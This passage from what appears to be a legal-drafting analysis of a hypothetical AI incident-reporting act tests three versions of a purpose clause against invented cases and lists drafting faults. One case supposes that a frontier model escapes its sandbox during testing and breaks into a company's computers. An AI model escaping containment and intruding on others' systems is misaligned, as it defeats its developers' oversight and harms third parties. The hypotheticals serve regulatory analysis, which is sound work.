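| Section 5, power | The Agency may require a developer to provide information about any event involving its frontier model, if this would serve the purpose of this Act. |
| Section 6, power | The Agency may designate a general-purpose AI model as a frontier model, if this would serve the purpose of this Act. |

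The definition of a major incident takes its thresholds from California's SB 53 but is simpler. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 also requires one of three kinds of dangerous conduct and excludes some harms, such as those from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

The three versions of section 2 are:

- **Innovation and trust:** "The purpose of this Act is to promote innovation in artificial intelligence and strengthen public trust in it."
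- **General safety:** "The purpose of this Act is to make artificial intelligence safer."
- **Mass casualties:** "The purpose of this Act is to help the Agency detect and reduce the risk that general-purpose AI models will contribute to harm, from individual injuries and losses to mass casualties, whether or not anyone intends it. The Agency shall give greater weight to the risk of mass casualties."

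The mass casualties version specifies the severity of the possible harm but leaves the causes open. "Whether or not anyone intends it" covers a model that escapes human control, so a developer could not argue that the Act is only about criminals. The clause refers to "general-purpose AI models" because "frontier models" would exclude the models the Agency might want to designate under section 6. "Help the Agency detect and reduce" is deliberately modest because the Act lets officials collect information but not ban anything.

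### Four hypothetical cases

#### A $5 million breach

During a test, a frontier model escapes from its sandbox and breaks into a shipping company's computers. Nobody is hurt, and the company loses $5 million.

The developer does not have to report the breach under section 4, because no one is injured and the loss is half of one per cent of the financial threshold. No version of section 2 changes this, even the one about mass casualties, although the escape is the kind of event that might come before a disaster.

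The Agency may still hear about the breach and demand the model's activity logs under section 5. Under the mass casualties version it has a strong case, because the logs may show how a model gets past its developer's controls and the clause covers the $5 million loss itself. The general safety version supports the demand nearly as well. Under the innovation and trust version, both sides could quote the same sentence. The Agency could argue that the public will trust the industry more if officials look into such breaches, and the developer could reply that handing over its logs would slow its research.

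If the legislature wants to hear of every escape without having to ask, it must amend section 4.

#### Fifty injuries, then fifty-one

A frontier model that runs a water treatment plant adds far too much chlorine and seriously injures 50 people. The developer has no duty to report this, because the definition requires more than 50, but would have to report it if one more person were seriously injured.

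Like other thresholds, this one looks arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo compare thresholds to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which could as well have been 66, and note that governments set such limits anyway. A legislature that thinks 50 is too high can choose a lower number, but cannot use a purpose clause to soften the threshold.

The clause might matter if the parties disagree about whether to count the fifty-first person. Suppose she had trouble breathing, spent one night in hospital and recovered. The Act does not define "serious injury", so the Agency could cite the mass casualties version, which covers harm down to individual injuries, and argue that an Act meant to detect danger should count her. If the Act carried heavy fines, the developer would answer that a court should read the duty narrowly, and that the clause gives most weight to much larger disasters. The developer might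 well win. A definition based on days in hospital would prevent the argument.

#### Two accidents with 30 injuries each

An attacker uses a frontier model to write malicious software and releases it once. On Monday the software disables the controls of a chemical plant, and on Thursday it does the same at a plant in another city. Each accident seriously injures 30 people.

If the attack as a whole is a "single incident", it has 60 victims and the developer must report it. If each accident is a separate incident, neither reaches the threshold. In federal law, as the House Office explains, singular words include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. That rule might have helped the Agency if the definition had said "an incident". But "single" is a fairly clear sign that the legislature did not want to add incidents together, so the Agency has to show there was only one.

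Courts have faced this problem before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers litigated whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. The outcome depended partly on whether each policy defined the word.

The mass casualties version gives the Agency a good argument for counting injuries by cause. The Act is meant to reveal whether models can contribute to large-scale harm, and one piece of software that injures 60 people is evidence that they can, even if the injuries happened on different days. The general safety version supports the same reading less specifically. The innovation and trust version is barely relevant.

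Now suppose a different attacker, unaware of the first, uses the same model to write the software for Thursday's attack. The two accidents have little in common except the model, and no version of section 2 could reasonably be read to treat them as a single incident.

A drafter can settle most of this by adding, "A single incident includes a series of events that result from the same attack or malfunction." The phrase "the same cause" would be riskier, because the Agency might claim that the model itself was the cause and add up every injury it had contributed to.

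#### A capable model below the threshold

A developer trains a model by distillation, using 6 × 10^25 operations, and tests show that it is as good at helping to design pathogens as the much larger model it imitates. It falls below the computing threshold, so it is not a frontier model. If it contributed to 200 serious injuries, the developer would have no duty to report them, whatever the purpose clause said.

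The Agency can change this in advance by designating the model under section 6, but the versions of the clause differ considerably in their support for designation. The innovation and trust version gives the Agency little reason to impose new duties. The general safety version allows the designation, but would also let the Agency designate a small chatbot that gives poor diet advice.

The mass casualties version has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It mentions individual injuries so that the Agency can ask about small incidents under section 5, but those words also apply to section 6. The instruction to give greater weight to mass casualties does not stop the Agency from designating the chatbot. Because the two powers need different limits, the better solution is to exclude section 6 from the purpose clause and let the Agency designate a model only "if it poses a material risk of mass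 casualties".

The purpose clause would matter more in a closer case. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The model is above the threshold only if fine-tuning counts as training. SB 53 expressly counts it, but the invented Act does not address the point. A court could use either the general safety or the mass casualties version of the clause to support counting all the computation, because fine-tuning, like the initial training, adds to what the model can do.

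#### Results

| Question | Innovation and trust | General safety | Mass casualties | Could the clause change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report the $5 million breach? | No | No | No | No |
| May the Agency demand the logs? | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Must the developer report 50 serious injuries? | No | No | No | No |
| Must it report 51? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
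| Does one night in hospital count as a serious injury? | No help | Slight support | Some support, with a good counter-argument | Possibly |
| Are two accidents from one attack a single incident? | No help | Some support | Good support | Yes |
| Are two unrelated attacks a single incident? | No | No | No | No |
| Is the 6 × 10^25 model covered automatically? | No | No | No | No |
| May the Agency designate it? | Doubtful | Yes, along with many harmless models | Yes, but the power is still too wide | Yes |
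| Does fine-tuning count towards the threshold? | No help | Some support | Some support | Yes |

The clause matters only where the operative text contains an undefined word or refers to the purpose. If a drafter deleted the references to purpose from sections 5 and 6 and defined "serious injury", "single incident" and "trained", the three versions would produce almost the same results.

### Faults to look for

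The easiest fault to find is a preamble that overstates what the Act's duties can achieve. Verbs such as "ensure", "prevent" and "eliminate" are the usual sign. Suppose the Frontier Model Incidents Act began by stating that it "ensures that no AI model will cause mass casualties". A reviewer looking for the section that does this would find only a duty to report and powers to ask questions and designate models. After a disaster, people would reasonably feel misled. The New Zealand guidance adds that such broad statements can expose officials to court challenges and even negligence claims.

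A finding that will become outdated tends to contain words like "now", "already", "recent" or "leading", or a count of companies. Finding (l) of SB 53 records that the major developers have "already voluntarily" adopted safety frameworks. The act made such frameworks compulsory about three months after the governor signed it, which made the finding outdated. "In September 2025 the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily" would have stayed true. Purpose clauses also become outdated, especially when many small amendments gradually reshape an act, so the New Zealand guidance recommends checking the clause again with each amendment.

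A reviewer can find unsupported facts by writing a source in the margin beside every factual sentence and seeing which sentences have none. Claims that something "will" happen or that "experts agree" are the most likely to lack one. A challenger can use one false finding to cast doubt on the rest, although the law in Carhart survived. For example, the best trial so far does not support the sentence "Frontier models enable novices to make biological weapons." A safer finding would cite the International AI Safety Report on the precautions developers took in 2025.

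A court is more likely to read a list as complete if all the examples are of one kind, like the weapons in finding (c) of SB 1047. The reviewer should imagine a serious danger the list omits and try to argue, on the company's behalf, that the law does not cover it. If the argument is easy to make, the drafter should add a different kind of example or replace the list with a description of the harm.

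Aims that cancel out can look sensible in a purpose clause. Finding (d) of SB 53 calls for policy that balances the benefits of AI against its material risks, which few people would oppose, but it gives neither side any particular weight. The problem becomes clear when two people argue a real dispute from the text. In the case of the $5 million breach, the Agency and the developer could both rely on "innovation" and "trust", and the clause wouldn't help a judge decide who should win. The sponsors can rank the aims or drop one. If they can't agree to do either, they should move both to the committee report, where no court has to treat them as enacted law.
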